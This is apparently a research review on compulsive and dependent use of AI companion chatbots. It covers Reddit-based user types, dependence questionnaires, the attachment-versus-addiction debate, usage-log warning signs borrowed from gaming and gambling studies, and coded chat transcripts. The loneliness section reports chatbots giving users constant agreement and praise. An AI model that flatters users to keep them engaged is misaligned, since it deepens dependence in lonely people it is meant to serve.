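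At most 22 entries in this group, fewer than one in five, mentioned maladaptive daydreaming. Some of the other users may daydream compulsively without knowing the term, so the overlap could be larger. For those who did mention it, chatbots made the fantasies more lifelike. One person who daydreamed about a celebrity built a chatbot that copied his way of speaking almost perfectly, and found it especially hard to resist once it also had his voice.

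Users in the **pseudosocial companion** group talked to the chatbot every day as if they were in a relationship with it, and it gradually took attention away from other parts of their lives. Some were upset when they reflected on this. One remembered crying over the time spent on something imaginary, continuing because it felt good, and ending up lonely again. This may be why trouble managing emotions was about twice as common in this group as among role-players.

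Loneliness came up in 23 entries. One person had moved away and gone years without kind human contact before using a chatbot, and another started using chatbots to make up for a lack of friends and partners. People also mentioned the chatbot's constant agreement and praise, and three said it was a relief to talk to something they couldn't hurt. The benefits could also be real, and one person in this group credited a "comfort bot" with helping them work through trauma and seek medical help.

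A survey by Fröbel, Louis and Kenning (2026), *On the Dark Side of AI Companions*, supports the connection with loneliness. They questioned 280 Replika users and 274 Character.AI users recruited through a website for paid online tasks. People who had more trouble controlling their use reported more pathological use, and this link was stronger among lonely people. Among Replika users, its strength was 0.64 for the lonelier group and 0.43 for the less lonely group; among Character.AI users, it was 0.94 and 0.51. The measures of poor control and pathological use overlap, since both concern compulsion, and a survey taken once can't show whether loneliness makes people vulnerable or results from the habit.

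In the same survey, people who used the chatbot to improve their mood were no more likely than others to have trouble controlling their use, once the researchers allowed for how much they preferred it to other relationships. That preference was strongly linked to poor control. So if Nadia came to prefer her characters to her friends, that would be a stronger warning sign than her habit of relaxing with a story after work.

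**Endless information-seeking.** People in this group asked one question after another and told themselves they were being productive. One noticed a headache and brain fog, and said the chatbot had damaged their attention span more than Instagram or YouTube had. Another felt anxious at the thought of going back to Google, because web pages take so long to get to the point. Shen and colleagues identified no typical background for these users, such as loneliness. This type is based on only 13 entries and may be a form of compulsive web browsing.

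Sexual content appeared in 23 entries. The researchers didn't make it a fourth type, because they saw it as one use of a chatbot rather than a separate way of relating to one. Sexual content also wasn't strongly tied to any one of the three types.

### What people said helped them cut back

In 79 entries, people said whether something they had tried was helpful. The most common attempt was to stop or cut down, often by deleting the app. Of the 28 people who tried this, 13 found it helpful and 15 didn't.

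Two strategies seemed to work much better for role-players: taking up a hobby, and replacing the chatbot with a similar activity, such as writing the stories themselves, drawing, gaming or role-playing with other people. These strategies got good reviews in 18 of 19 entries. One person advised choosing a hobby that matches the characters, such as learning to cook if the characters are chefs.

All four companion users who tried spending more time with people found it useful, but none of the three role-players who tried it did. If it worked equally well for both groups, a split this clean would come up by chance only about once in 35 times. But the researchers compared several strategies across three types of user, so one striking pattern isn't strong evidence. The difference does make sense, though, because a new friend gives someone who uses a chatbot for lack of friends what they were missing,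 whereas a role-player like Paul would still want to know how the story ends.

The figure of 18 out of 19 is probably too high. People who take up drawing but still chat until three in the morning may not think of drawing as a failed strategy, and so may never write about it. Some of the substitutes, which included gaming and daydreaming, also carry risks. A person with a history of maladaptive daydreaming who replaces the chatbot with daydreams may still have the same problem, in a form that no app can record.

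### Companion roles in "Frictionless Love"

Agarwal and colleagues studied whether the role a chatbot plays in someone's life is linked to signs of addiction. They gathered posts from seven Reddit forums about AI companions, more than 60 percent of them from the Replika forum. They then used a language model, Llama 3.3, to pick out 8,207 passages in which a person described an exchange with a companion. The model also assigned the companion in each exchange a role, based on what it did there, and the researchers grouped these roles into ten categories. Friends accounted for 36 percent of the exchanges, romantic partners for 31 percent and coaches for 13 percent. The other categories were guardian, therapist, artist, twin, soulmate, philosopher and caretaker.

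The model also checked each exchange for six signs based on Griffiths's components. Mood modification was the most common sign overall, and the model marked it in 38 percent of exchanges with romantic partners. Salience was most common with soulmates (32 percent) and romantic partners (29 percent). Disruption of daily life, by contrast, was most common with coaches (25 percent), followed by guardians (19 percent) and friends (17 percent).

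The paper's labels aren't reliable enough to show that worries about AI girlfriends are misdirected. In one example, a person sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was then "blushing and squirming" and distracted at work. The paper labels this as both mood modification and salience, though it describes one flirtatious moment, and anyone with a new human partner could have written it. The instructions to the model use a person who wants to quit but feels they would "go crazy" without the chatbot as the example of life disruption. That is closer to withdrawal, and it doesn't mention damage to work or relationships.

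Each role also applies to a single exchange, so one companion can have several. In another of the paper's examples, a companion called Riku is a boyfriend when he sends hugs and a mentor when he tells the user to share good news with real people. The 25 percent therefore doesn't describe a group of people who use coaching chatbots, and it may partly reflect what people discuss with a coach. Someone who asks for help because they are failing a course will mention the course, and a language model could easily misclassify the failure as an effect of the chatbot.

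To check the model's labels, Agarwal and colleagues had six people with master's degrees in computer science or psychology judge a sample of 40 exchanges, with three people judging each exchange. The model's addiction labels were 80 percent accurate, which is respectable for such a vague task. But only about five of the 40 exchanges would have involved a coach, too few to show whether the model makes more mistakes about coaches than about boyfriends. A modest difference in errors could produce the gap between 17 and 25 percent.

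### Questionnaires for chatbot dependence

Questionnaires avoid one problem with Reddit posts because everyone answers the same questions, including people who have nothing to complain about. One of the main questionnaires is the LLM-D12, named after large language models, the technology behind chatbots. People rate its 12 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree") while thinking of the model they use most. Their answers give separate scores for instrumental dependency (relying on the chatbot for tasks and decisions) and relationship dependency (relying on it emotionally).

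*Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) gives four of the task statements in English. One is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". The others are about feeling more rewarded when completing tasks with the chatbot, asking for its support in decisions one could make alone with some effort, and not realizing how much time one spends "immersed in it".

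That last statement could mislead anyone who uses the scale to look for harmful immersion. Paul loses track of time in a fantasy story, but agreeing with the statement would raise his score for *task* dependence. He could agree with it and reject the other three. Nadia might also agree, since losing track of time is part of what immersion means, so the statement wouldn't distinguish her from Paul.

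The division between task and emotional dependence seems to hold across languages. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) found the same two groups of statements in a Spanish-speaking sample, although one statement about using the chatbot solely as a tool fitted the emotional group poorly. People who used chatbots several times a day scored higher on task dependence than people who used them less than daily. Emotional dependence did not differ between these groups, though it rose somewhat with overall frequency of use. An office worker who consults a chatbot twenty times a day may feel no attachment to it, so counting visits is a poor way to find emotionally dependent people.

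The scoring instructions also allow researchers to add the two scores. The total is hard to interpret, because it can be the same for that office worker and for someone who hardly uses the chatbot for tasks but can't get through an evening without it.

Other questionnaires measure different things. In a survey described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, one questionnaire asked how strong a bond people felt with the AI they used. Another asked about failed attempts to cut back, which come closer to harm. A third measured the tendency to see machines as human, with statements such as "I think AI is alive".

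None of these scores is a sound basis for deciding who is ill. The LLM-D12 instructions explain how to add up the answers but give no score above which someone counts as dependent. No chatbot questionnaire appears to have a cutoff that clinicians have checked by interviewing people. Checking one would be difficult because there is no official diagnosis of chatbot dependence, so clinicians have no agreed criteria to apply in the interviews. Researchers studying daydreaming had to write their own criteria before interviewing anyone, and many of the students flagged by the questionnaire turned out not to meet them.

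Without such a check, a questionnaire can make most users look dependent. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) mentions a study of 1,000 users in which 76 percent showed light to moderate dependence. That figure may accurately describe how much people rely on chatbots, but a label that covers three-quarters of users doesn't help identify the few who are missing classes.

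### Is it attachment?

These scales use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for different things, and sometimes for the same thing. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) reviewed research on problematic AI use and found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence. Five measured it with concepts from addiction, even though they were studying something more like attachment.

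In a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, the clinical psychologist Onour Impram, with Attila Szabo and other colleagues, examined what such studies had measured. Dolan (2026) describes the review's argument in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. Psychologists use "attachment" to mean more than fondness or frequent contact. In the classic theory, which began with children and their caregivers, a bond must serve four functions. The examples in the table are invented.

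| Function | What the person does | Example with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Wants to stay near the other | Opens the app in every spare moment to be with the same character |
| Safe haven | Turns to the other when distressed | Goes to the character first after a quarrel |
| Secure base | Explores the world more confidently because of the other | Talks over a new club with the character, then joins it |
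| Separation distress | Is upset when apart from the other | Is miserable while the service is down |

Impram, Szabo and colleagues checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against the functions of attachment and strict criteria for addiction. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these machines, but that the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. In a survey of student Replika users, for example, 90 percent reported loneliness and 90 percent felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is at most one part of attachment, and companionship would explain it equally well.

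Other researchers think chatbots already pass. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) reports that Replika has evoked attachment behaviors like those in human relationships. It describes a standard on which people are strongly attached if they seek out the AI when upset, suffer when separated from it and consistently feel safe or comforted. This standard is easier to meet than the four-part test because it doesn't require a secure base, so the two sides could agree on every fact about a user and still disagree about whether to call the user attached. The researcher Julian De Freitas goes further, calling AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they answer instantly, steadily affirm the user and rarely reject anyone, according to Harvard's D3 Institute. He distinguishes secure attachment to a companion, which can be good for people, from dysfunctional attachment, which can make them anxious.

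Part of the confusion comes from overlap between attachment theory and addiction theory. Misery during an outage counts as separation distress in attachment theory and withdrawal in addiction theory. Going to the chatbot for comfort counts as either using a safe haven or mood modification, and wanting to be with it all day counts as either closeness or salience. A researcher who observes only these three behaviors can't tell which theory fits. The theories differ on the secure base, which appears only in attachment theory, and on conflict and relapse, which appear only in addiction theory. It would be more informative to ask whether using the chatbot helps people engage with the rest of the world or keeps them from it.

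Showing that someone is attached to a chatbot also wouldn't show that it harms them. A shy person who talks to a companion chatbot and then joins a club is better off, yet meets the hardest of the four tests for attachment, which Paul might fail because he stays at home.

### Is it addiction?

The UBC researchers and the skeptics disagree most sharply about addiction. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), Karen Shen says their paper is the first to make "a strong case for AI addiction". Dongwook Yoon, the senior author, calls it a growing problem and criticizes researchers who "deny it's even a real issue". In the paper, Shen and colleagues accept that researchers shouldn't turn everyday habits into illnesses, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed hurts people too.

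Yoon is right that the harm is real for at least some people, given the 45 accounts of failed attempts to cut down. Impram, Szabo and colleagues don't deny this, but they say that relying on a chatbot for reassurance isn't automatically a disorder. In their view, use becomes problematic when people lose control of it, let it crowd out other priorities or carry on despite harm. Some of the Reddit writers seem to fit that description, but posts collected at one time can't show that the problem is growing or that it is a distinct addiction. The chatbot may be a new outlet for the people who already daydreamed compulsively, and loneliness may be the main problem for some of the lonely writers.

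The critical review has weaknesses too. It covers research only up to 2025, so it doesn't include the study that the UBC researchers presented in 2026. The records of the original literature search were lost, so the reviewers rechecked each source, and they don't claim that their set of 12 studies is complete. Two of the 12 had not yet been peer reviewed. More importantly, addiction could be common even though the 12 studies failed to demonstrate it, if few of them measured control and impairment well enough to detect it.

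Another review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion* (2026), similarly finds that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder. Vasiliu describes distress among Replika users who lost access to its erotic role-play as similar to withdrawal, "even if not clinically diagnosable". *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* (2026) nevertheless sorts students by their risk of AI addiction and examines exercise as a treatment. Exercise will probably do the students little harm, but those told they are at risk of an addiction may worry about a habit that wasn't hurting them.

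*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), an editorial, suggests that clinicians can assess people without settling the argument if they consider three things separately: how strong the attachment is, how flexibly the person can pause or adjust their use, and whether they are distressed or functioning worse. Someone could love a companion and grieve when it changes, yet have no problem with the other two. Nadia might be like this in a year. Paul's trouble would show up in the second and third, even if he cared nothing for his characters and only wanted to see what happened next.

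The editorial adds cautions that would apply to any service trying to identify people like Paul. Frequent use isn't enough to show inflexibility, because a person may depend on the chatbot for practical help or have no better alternative. A clinician should also ask how the person was doing before they started using the chatbot, since it can't have caused poor sleep that began two years before the first chat. The three-part assessment is only a proposal, and nobody has yet worked out which scores should cause concern.

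## Usage records: time, frequency and timing

Paul may never fill in a questionnaire about his chatbot, but the company that runs it stores the time of every message he sends. From those times and from billing and account records, the company can learn a lot about how he uses it without reading his messages. The table shows what a month of records might look like for Nadia and Paul.

| What the service counts | Nadia | Paul |
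|---|---|---|
| Hours a day | Three | Three |
| Session length | Three hours | Three hours |
| Days in a row | Five, then a weekend off | Thirty |
| Time of day | Eight to eleven in the evening | Midnight to three in the morning |
| Return after logging off | The next evening | Sometimes within ten minutes |
| Spending | A monthly subscription | The same subscription |
| Attempts to leave | None | Four deletions, each followed by a return |
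| Change since spring | From one hour a day to three | Same hours, but two hours later at night |

The first two rows are identical, and in the last one Nadia arguably looks worse, because her use has tripled.

Some of these counts are hard to make. The company has to decide how long a pause ends a session, and whether an open app with nobody typing counts as use. It can see that Paul deleted his account, but may not notice if he only removed the app from his phone. If he comes back with a new email address, his record starts again from zero.

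### Recorded play time and well-being

Game companies keep similar records, and researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute have persuaded several to share them. An early study, *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021), matched survey answers with two weeks of play records for 471 players of a *Plants vs. Zombies* game and 2,756 players of *Animal Crossing*. People who played more felt slightly better. Ten more hours of play over the two weeks was associated with well-being that was 0.10 standard deviations higher in the first game and 0.06 higher in the second. Play time accounted for only about 1 percent of the differences in how people felt.

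The players estimated their own playing time poorly. On average they overestimated by only 1.6 hours in one game and half an hour in the other, but individuals were often off by more than ten hours in either direction. Recorded time accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in reported time. This is a problem for the surveys of gaming motives, including the one in which hours mattered less for men with strong escape motives, because they relied on players' own estimates.

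In a larger study, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) obtained records for 38,935 players of seven games and surveyed them up to three times, two weeks apart. As in the diary studies, they compared each person's heavier and lighter periods of play. An extra hour of play a day changed later life satisfaction by −0.04 points on an 11-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.09. Neither this effect nor the effect on mood was clearly different from zero. Vuorre and colleagues calculate that an average player would have to add about ten hours of play a day to notice a difference.

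Later studies had largely similar results. *Registered report evidence suggests no relationship between objectively tracked video game playtime* followed 414 Xbox players for 12 weeks and found no link between play time and later well-being that was large enough to matter. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) studied 703 Nintendo players and found that hours played didn't clearly predict well-being over any period tested, from one hour to one year. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect, partly because just over half of the players hadn't opened one of Nintendo's own games in the previous two weeks.

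In that study, people's ratings of whether gaming helped or interfered with their work, social life, thinking, emotions and routines predicted their well-being better than a year of play records did. The five ratings were averaged on a seven-point scale, and each additional point toward "helped" went with about 0.24 points more well-being on a five-point scale, however much the person played. This may be because unhappy people judge their hobbies more harshly.

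These studies are good evidence that playing time has little effect on the average player, but they could easily miss people like Paul. Suppose that 2 players in 100 lose one point of life satisfaction for each extra hour a day, and the other 98 aren't affected. The average loss would be 0.02 points, well within the interval that Vuorre and colleagues report. Their players' hours also varied by only about half an hour during the study, so it included few sudden shifts to heavy play. At most 3 percent of the people invited to take part responded, and someone whose gaming is ruining their life may be less likely than most to answer a survey about it.

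The researchers also dropped sessions longer than ten hours, about 2 percent of the total, because these often result from logging errors. Some may have been real, and those would matter to a service looking for harm.

### Hours and gaming disorder

Well-being is a broad measure, and a person can lose control of a game without feeling much worse. Hours correlate with symptoms of gaming disorder, but only weakly. *How much gaming is too much* found that the number of symptoms accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in weekly hours among the 14,740 players in the Hungarian survey. *The Reciprocal Relationships Among Impulsivity, Self-Control, Gaming Time, and Internet Gaming Disorder* found correlations between 0.18 and 0.28 among 2,238 Chinese adolescents, weaker than the link between escapism and disorder.

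Both studies used self-reported hours, and errors in those reports could hide part of the connection. *Red Box, Green Box* shows how much reported hours depend on how the question is asked. When researchers asked people with gaming disorder for their typical weekly hours, the average was 27.7, only about four hours more than for players without the disorder. When they asked the same people about two kinds of gaming time separately, the answers added up to 50.1 hours. Recorded hours might therefore separate the two groups better than surveys suggest.

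Hours of use and loss of control can also have opposite links to the same outcome. Karl Landsteiner University's *Gaming* (2026) describes a study of several thousand adolescents that linked uncontrolled gaming to lower scores on tests of thinking skills, but more time spent gaming to slightly higher scores on some of them. A service that used hours as a measure of loss of control would get the direction of the link wrong for those skills.

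### Playing late at night

Time of day might be more informative than total hours, since an hour of use at three in the morning probably replaces sleep. *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults* (Földes, 2026) tested this using Nintendo, Xbox and Steam records from 1,578 British and American adults. The study counted play between eleven at night and six in the morning. Its records are part of a larger collection that Ballou, Földes and colleagues describe in *Open Play*.

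People who played more at night rated their sleep slightly worse. Each additional ten minutes of late play a night went with a rise of about 0.9 percentage points in the chance that they rated it fairly bad or very bad. But they didn't sleep noticeably less. The data rule out a difference in sleep duration of more than about seven minutes for an additional 36 minutes of late play a night. Daytime sleepiness and well-being hardly differed either. Many of these players may have gone to bed later and got up later.

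In daily diaries from the American players, those who habitually played late slept worse than other people, but they didn't sleep clearly worse after playing later than they usually did. The diary study of daydreaming and sleep had the same pattern. Poor sleepers may turn to a game because they're already awake, in which case late play is more a sign of bad sleep than a cause of it.

Földes's results don't show whether Paul's late nights are harming him. Half of the players averaged less than ten minutes of late play a night, while Paul spends three hours in a story and then misses his morning class. Extending a trend from ten minutes to three hours would be guesswork. The results are evidence against using an alert that goes off whenever someone is online after midnight, because most of the people it flagged would be sleeping about as long as everyone else.

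### How gambling operators score accounts

Online gambling companies use account records to identify individual customers at risk. Each customer's account records every bet, deposit and withdrawal, so the operator has a complete history of what the person did on its site. The operator summarizes a period of that history in a few numbers and compares them with the numbers for customers whose later behavior it already knows.

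A study of 530 sports bettors at the company bwin, recounted in *Online Problem Gambling*, shows one way to analyze usage records. Braverman and Shaffer measured the intensity (how heavily each person bet), frequency (how often), variability (how much their betting varied) and trajectory (whether it was growing) of each person's first month of betting. Software then grouped bettors with similar patterns. In the group that looked riskiest, 70 percent later closed their accounts or excluded themselves from the site.

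Two of the four measures, variability and trajectory, describe how a person's betting changes, and neither requires a high total. So a customer who bets small amounts in growing bursts could look riskier than one who bets a larger, steady sum every Saturday. But the 70 percent is hard to interpret without the rate among the other bettors. People also close accounts because they're bored or have found better odds elsewhere.

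Most later scoring models learn from examples. The operator gives the software the records of customers who had a known outcome and of others who didn't, and the software finds the combinations of numbers that best separate the two groups. The outcome is often voluntary self-exclusion, which lets players block themselves from gambling for a period they choose (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2022, *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*). *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* lists four earlier studies that tried to predict self-exclusion and only two that tried to predict players' answers to questions about problem gambling.

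According to *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling*, records can predict self-exclusion "quite accurately". Operators like this outcome because their data already includes it, with a date. But it is an imperfect measure of harm, since a cautious customer may self-exclude before anything goes wrong, while another loses the rent money every month and never considers it. A model trained on self-exclusion identifies people who ask for help, and may miss those who most need someone else to notice. Self-exclusion doesn't always solve the problem either. In one study, self-excluders who came back went on to spend as much as before.

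Questionnaires are a better check because their questions are about the harm itself. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* describes French studies that compared thousands of players' records with their scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard questionnaire. Several other studies have also found that records and questionnaire scores are related. Yet people who answer an operator's survey may differ from those who don't, and someone hiding losses from their family may also leave them out of a questionnaire. Many studies also use data from a single operator, so they miss what its customers lose on other sites.

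Chatbot companies could copy most of this method, but they have no equivalent of gambling's most useful measure, the amount of money a customer has lost. That loss is itself a harm, and a gambling operator can calculate it exactly, even though it doesn't know how much the customer can afford to lose. Paul and Nadia pay the same chatbot subscription, but Paul is losing sleep and missing classes, which his bill doesn't show. Spending might reveal more on a service that charged by the message or sold extras to attached users, but people can also spend freely on a hobby they enjoy, and no one has shown that such purchases are associated with harm.

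A chatbot company could train its model on account deletion instead of self-exclusion, but it would run into the same difficulty, because people delete accounts over privacy, price or a new content filter. The model might end up predicting dissatisfaction with the company rather than harmful immersion.

### Heavy use and emotional use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and MIT, is the most detailed company study of chatbot records. The researchers used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations, so that nobody at the company had to read them. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", whom they followed from the first day each person ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages.

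Power users showed more emotional cues than the other users, in some categories more than twice as many. But even among the roughly 6,000 power users whose conversations were mostly in English, the majority showed most of the cues rarely or never. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. A list of ChatGPT's heaviest users would therefore consist largely of people who use it for ordinary things, such as practicing a language or talking through a work problem.

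Over three months, most power users' emotional cues held steady or became less common, while a small group showed them increasingly often. Some of the decline may reflect how people entered the study, since someone who joined on an unusually intense day, perhaps after a quarrel, would probably have calmer days afterward whatever the chatbot did. The increases are harder to explain this way, but Phang and colleagues note that they may come from events in people's lives.

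In the same paper, Phang and colleagues divided participants in the four-week trial described earlier into ten equal groups by total chatting time. Only the groups with the most use showed clear increases in emotional dependence and problematic use, and clear decreases in time spent with other people. This is some reason to look at the heaviest users first. But each group had only about 98 people, the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, and 1,558 of the 2,539 people recruited didn't complete the trial.

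Seven months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI looked for exclusive attachment at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to emotional overreliance. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that this came to about 1.2 million people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

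The true number could be much lower or much higher. If the system wrongly flagged one in every thousand unaffected users, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes, unless the estimate already corrects for them. OpenAI says that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and that small changes in method can shift the figures a lot. The system can also miss real cases, because it can only flag what people write. It would miss Paul, for example, in any week when he wrote only about dragons. The figure also covers a single week, so if different people show signs in different weeks, more than 0.15 percent will do so over a year.

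ChatGPT is a general assistant, and the share could be far higher on a service built around characters.

### Character.AI users who shared their chats

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. For an extra payment, 237 of them also donated chats containing 464,687 messages in total. The researchers measured companionship in three ways and checked how each related to well-being, controlling for how intensely people used the service.

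| How the researchers identified companionship | How common it was | Association with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| The person named it as their main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of those surveyed | −0.48 |
| The person described their most-used chatbot in such terms, for example as a friend or partner | 51.0% of those surveyed | −0.32 |
| Donated chats contained it | 92.9% of donors, in at least one chat | −0.27 for a larger share of such chats |

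If Character.AI had asked people at sign-up what they wanted, it would have missed most of those who later called a character their friend. The 92.9 percent figure is less reliable. The paper also reports that 47.8 percent of donors who hadn't named companionship as their main reason had such a chat. Most donors hadn't named it, so the two figures can't both be right. Romantic scenes also count, and they appeared in the chats of 79 percent of donors who came mainly for entertainment. Many of those scenes may have been part of a story, like the ones Nadia writes.

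All three measures of companionship were associated with lower well-being. Intense use was associated with higher well-being in the full survey, but not among the people who donated chats. Among people who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, heavy users were about as well off as light users. The association between intensity and well-being was 0.30 for users in general and 0.31 lower for this group, which makes it close to zero.

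A company could not calculate this intensity score from its logs. Only two of its seven questions, on daily time and the number of chatbots, concern behavior that leaves a record. The other five are about emotional connection and daily routine.

Willingness to share personal matters was a clearer warning sign. Among people who came mainly for companionship, those more willing to confide in the chatbot reported lower well-being, while among other users they reported slightly higher well-being. But neither this pattern nor the one for intensity was statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues instead used people's descriptions to identify companionship.

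People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, and they may already have been unhappy. The survey also found no evidence that the chatbots made up for the lack of close relationships. Still, well-being was more consistently linked to what people wanted from the chatbot than to how intensely they used it, and a log of times and dates doesn't record what they wanted.

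### Which counts are informative

No study seems to have tested these counts by interviewing the chatbot users they flag, so any ranking of the counts has to rely on evidence from gambling and games, and on common sense.

**Hours a day** are weak evidence of harm, except at the extreme. Someone who averages fourteen hours a day for a month has ten left for sleep, meals, work and everyone they know, and has almost certainly cut back on at least one of these. An average that high justifies a closer look even without earlier records for comparison, though the explanation may be a shared account or a long illness. Three hours a day is compatible with almost any kind of life. A lasting rise from one hour to three is a little more informative, but it would flag Nadia, and in the game studies such changes had no effect on the average player.

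**Session length and days in a row** are even weaker signs of harm on their own. Long sessions suit long stories, and many people do something they enjoy every day. The loss of a break the person used to take could matter. If Nadia's record used to show gaps on weekends she spent with friends, and those gaps closed one after another, that would be more worrying than a third hour of chatting on a Tuesday.

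**Use at night** also needs to be compared with the person's own past use. A nurse on night shifts, a parent with a newborn and a traveler whose phone shows the wrong time zone could all have records like Paul's. One late night is weak evidence, as the gaming diaries suggest. But if someone who used to stop at 11 p.m. now stops at 3 a.m. on weeknights, for weeks, either their schedule has changed or they have trouble stopping.

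**Speed of return** has some indirect support as a warning sign, because players who want to get back to a game as soon as possible report more symptoms of disorder. A quick return in a usage log may reflect that wish, or it may only mean that a phone call interrupted a scene. Interruptions are a less likely explanation when someone starts coming back within minutes most nights after months of not doing so.

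**Failed attempts to leave** are the best single count, and they can be interpreted without comparing them with earlier use. Each one means that the person wanted to stop and failed, which is close to what clinicians mean by impaired control. The proposed criteria for maladaptive daydreaming include the same sign, and dozens of the Reddit users who called themselves addicted to chatbots described it. One deletion followed by a return may only mean that the person changed their mind, but four in a year are hard to explain that way. The count still misses everyone who has never tried to quit. It also raises a privacy problem, because the company could only know about Paul's four deletions if it kept a record of him after each one, even though he had asked it to delete his records.

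## Conversation transcripts read by people and by models

A usage log can show that Paul came back at midnight, but not whether he wanted the next chapter or had nobody else to talk to. His messages might show this, but researchers can seldom read them because chats are private. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that works around this by reading court documents and having AI systems play the user in simulated conversations. But court cases come from the worst outcomes, and a simulated user can't actually lose sleep. Chats that real people share with researchers are better evidence, but few are available.

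### Separating reliance from harm

Nguyen and colleagues drew up two lists for reading such chats. One has 14 behaviors that may be part of emotional overreliance, taken from 44 earlier studies. The other has 35 harms, taken from 69 papers on relationships, both between people and with AI. Twenty of the harms, such as sadness or lost confidence, affect the person, ten affect a particular relationship, and five affect the person's wider social life. Because the lists are separate, researchers can check whether reliance and harm occur together instead of assuming that they do.

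A harm counted only if something in the chat connected it to the chatbot. For example, sadness because the chatbot seemed cold counted, but a user's stated grief for a parent did not.

The lists of behaviors and harms still overlap. Emotional dependence is one of the behaviors, and "dependency" and "attachment" are among the harms, making up 24 of the 117 that coders marked. One example of dependency is a user who thanked the chatbot and said that talking to it had brought some relief. Any connection between reliance and harm therefore comes partly from this overlap.

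The harm list also fits Paul's case badly. It has no category for missed work or classes, and it mentions insomnia only as an example of a physical problem, a category the coders never used. If Paul told his chatbot that he was failing a course because of it, the coders would have no obvious place to record that.

### The donated chats

The chats come from *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used the paid-research website Prolific to recruit American adults who used Replika or Character.AI. Participants got $5 for a survey and another $15 if they shared their chat history, which 167 of the 303 did. Nguyen and colleagues dropped 37 people who had sent only screenshots, then removed the transcripts that were purely role-play, leaving 114 transcripts from 110 people.

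Most of the histories were short. Before the role-play was removed, the median donor's history had 47 messages, counting both sides, a total Paul could easily exceed in one night. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours, although some ran for many months. This is hard to reconcile with the report by Hwang and colleagues that 139 of the 167 donors shared records covering more than a month. If the shorter figure is right, most of these transcripts can't show a habit growing, let alone a failed attempt to stop. Donors also chose what to share, and people who were ashamed of their chats may not have been willing to share them for $15.

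Five of the researchers, from computer science and communication, coded the transcripts. Three to five of them read each transcript in order and independently marked every user message with the labels that applied. They then saw one another's labels, could dispute them, and kept only those that a majority supported. The researchers measured agreement before this discussion with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. The median was 0.73 for the behaviors and 0.78 for the harms, which is good for judgments of this kind. Agreement was lowest, at 0.53, for compulsive return, the behavior closest to Paul's problem.

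### What the coders found

At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2 percent), but in 9.8 percent of the 12,726 user messages. Harms appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5 percent).

| Behavior | What the user does | Messages | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine companion | Treats the chatbot as a friend or partner, or as having feelings and experiences | 457 | 58 |
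| Sharing private life | Tells it about family, health, money or feelings | 608 | 35 |
| Trust | Treats its advice or opinion on personal matters as credible | 201 | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on it for comfort, calm or closeness | 178 | 16 |
| Deference | Lets it interpret the user's feelings or make important personal judgments | 87 | 13 |
| Emotional contagion | Changes mood visibly in response to its words | 32 | 9 |
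| Distress at a broken role | Gets upset when it doesn't act as expected | 42 | 8 |
| Distress after conflict | Feels hurt, rejected or betrayed by it | 24 | 6 |
| Exclusivity | Describes it as understanding or supporting the user as no person does | 16 | 5 |
| No need for others | Says that talking to it reduces the wish for human company | 5 | 5 |
| Feeling less alone | Says that it fills a gap in human contact | 7 | 4 |
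| Identity | Describes it as part of who the user is | 26 | 3 |
| Attachment distress | Fears losing it, or grieves over changes in it | 27 | 2 |
| Compulsive return | Keeps coming back despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 |

The 63.2 percent is not the share of people who rely on a chatbot too much, because someone who mentioned once that their parents had been fighting would count toward it. The behaviors closest to compulsive or exclusive reliance were rare. Exclusivity, no need for others and compulsive return appeared in at most 11 transcripts in total.

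Five transcripts contained 60.7 percent of the messages that showed any of the behaviors, and the top two contained 43 percent. The message counts in the table therefore mostly describe a few people. A typical transcript with any of these behaviors had only four such messages. OpenAI similarly found that emotional cues were concentrated in a small group of ChatGPT's heaviest users.

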